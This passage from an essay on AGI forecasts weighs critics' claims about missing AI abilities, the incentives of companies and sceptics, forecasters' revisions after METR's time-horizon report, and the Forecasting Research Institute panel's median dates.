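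Slow adoption can delay capability itself where AI has to learn on the job, as in the law firms. The delay is smallest in AI research, because AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without anyone else's permission. So this objection is weakest against the automation of AI research, the milestone on which the shortest forecasts depend.

### Is something essential missing?

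In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question behind this result was about a method, not a date, although people often cite the result as a forecast that AGI is far off. Companies change how they train models as well as scaling up what they have, and a respondent could have expected those changes to lead to AGI by 2030. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had been publicly available for only a few months, and some respondents may have had earlier systems in mind.

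Three well-known critics have been more specific. Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for neural networks, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and published a set of puzzles to test that ability. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that language models could not learn how the physical world works from text.

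| Critic | Ability said to be missing | What models have shown since |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2024 | Turning any written proof into a form a computer can check | Done for some extremely long proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Marcus, 2024 | Nobel-level discoveries with little human help | Solutions to two Millennium Prize problems, one with a mathematician guiding the search |
| Marcus, 2024 | Prize-winning books with little human help | No clear case, though Todd cites a quiz in which readers preferred AI's prose to famous authors' over half the time |
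| Chollet, 2019 | Working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples | OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the first set in December 2024; Chollet then released a harder one |
| LeCun, 2022 | Knowing that a phone lying on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2024 | Lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world | Agents plan software jobs that take people a day; robots are still poor at housework |

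A critic can be right that today's models lack an ability but badly wrong about how long they will lack it. Critics were right that early language models reasoned badly, and the models failed the puzzles for years. New training methods helped o3 to succeed, so Chollet could fairly say that scaling alone had not been enough. But developers found those methods quickly.

Some critics of short forecasts have made predictions that don't fit well with a wait of many decades. In 2025 Chollet said his estimate of the wait for AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. In January of that year LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current type of language model in three to five years, and he later left Meta to found a company that works on alternatives.

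The chance of AI arriving within five years depends on how likely researchers are to find the missing ideas each year. If the chance of finding a single missing idea is 2% a year, as assumed earlier, the chance of finding it within five years is about 10%, but at 20% a year it is 67%. One reason to take the higher rate seriously is that reinforcement learning for long reasoning arrived within two years of ChatGPT.

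A related worry is that progress from present methods will soon slow. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, reported that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing power. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same doubling time in November, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the prediction extends through 2027.

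Kirgis and colleagues saw agents fail at judgement, which is a more current candidate for a missing ability than most in the table. If agents a year from now have better tools and more time but still abandon good ideas after one weak experiment, this objection will deserve a higher rank.

### Incentives and fashion

Anthropic benefits if investors believe that its AI is speeding up its own improvement. It first sold shares to the public this autumn, and it decided which parts of METR's report to withhold. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but METR could see nothing without Anthropic's cooperation. However, Anthropic made its claim about acceleration in a document for its stock-market listing, and investors can sue over false statements in such documents.

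Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"), argue that AI companies spent the summer advertising feats of hacking and mathematics that looked less impressive once experts examined them. In their view, the hacking incidents were security failures, and talk of runaway models shifts the blame from a company to its product. They may be right about who is to blame, but their claim that the mathematical results were less novel than advertised now looks less convincing, because a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

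Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and served from the start to attract funding. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that gives a date for "AI" without defining it, but the objection does not apply to a forecast that states which work a machine will do, how well and at what cost.

Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun's company needs investors who believe that language models will fall short. Chollet co-founded a company pursuing a different approach. Kapoor and colleagues set out their position when announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will study the bottlenecks they believe in. These interests do not make them wrong, and we can judge their evidence without guessing at their motives. We should judge the AI companies' evidence the same way, except where they keep it secret.

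#### Moving with the news

Many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier within days of METR's report. Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", and evidence against earlier dates, such as OpenAI's survey, did appear that same month. Mowshowitz replies that much of the change came from people making revisions they should have made earlier, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. He also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

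A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to make her date earlier should make it earlier now. If she is responding sensibly to news, her revisions should therefore go in both directions. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, which counts in its favour, even though the swings make each new date look less reliable.

Cotra's experience shows how easily a careful forecaster can overreact. In January, she forecast that METR's time horizon would likely be about 15 to 40 hours at the end of 2026. She abandoned that forecast as too low after a single result of about 12 hours, even though the result's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure fell well inside her original range.

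### The panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is useful here because most of its members have no stake in a particular date. The dates it published in June 2026 are for a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". They are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists.

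| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

Overall, the experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so their chance for 2031 must be lower. The wording makes the date a little later, since a system could exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it met the definition.

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The 80% horizon was about 5.4 hours in November if it is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as assumed earlier. At the present pace it will pass eight hours early in 2027. The experts expected a wait of about four years, but it will probably be about nine months, which would make their estimate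 about five times too long.

If the experts were equally wrong about AGI, their forecast of 24 years would shrink to about five, and AGI would arrive in about 2031. The superforecasters were wrong by a factor of nearly three, so the same correction would shorten their forecast from 21 years to about eight, which gives 2034.

This correction may not apply fully to forecasts of AGI. The software question is about one kind of work, in which AI improves fastest, while the date for AGI, like the date for HLMI, depends on the occupation AI takes longest to learn. A panellist whose forecast for programmers was seven years too late could still be right about diplomats, who learn from private negotiations that leave few records. Her forecast for diplomats would be doubtful if AI also started to improve at diplomacy much faster than she expected.

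Superforecasters also start from the assumption that dramatic changes are rare. Williams gives this as a general reason to be sceptical of enthusiasts, who are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history. But he also reports that the assumption misled superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

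The simple rule based on 70 years of AI research gave about a 7% chance of human-level AI within five years, or odds of 14 to 1 against. To move from that starting point to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 14 times as likely to appear if human-level AI is less than five years away as it is if the wait is longer. Today's systems are certainly more likely in the first case, but it is hard to say whether they are 14 times as likely. Similar systems might also exist ten or fifteen years before human-level AI, when computers are far ahead in mathematics and programming but still can't do the work of a few occupations.
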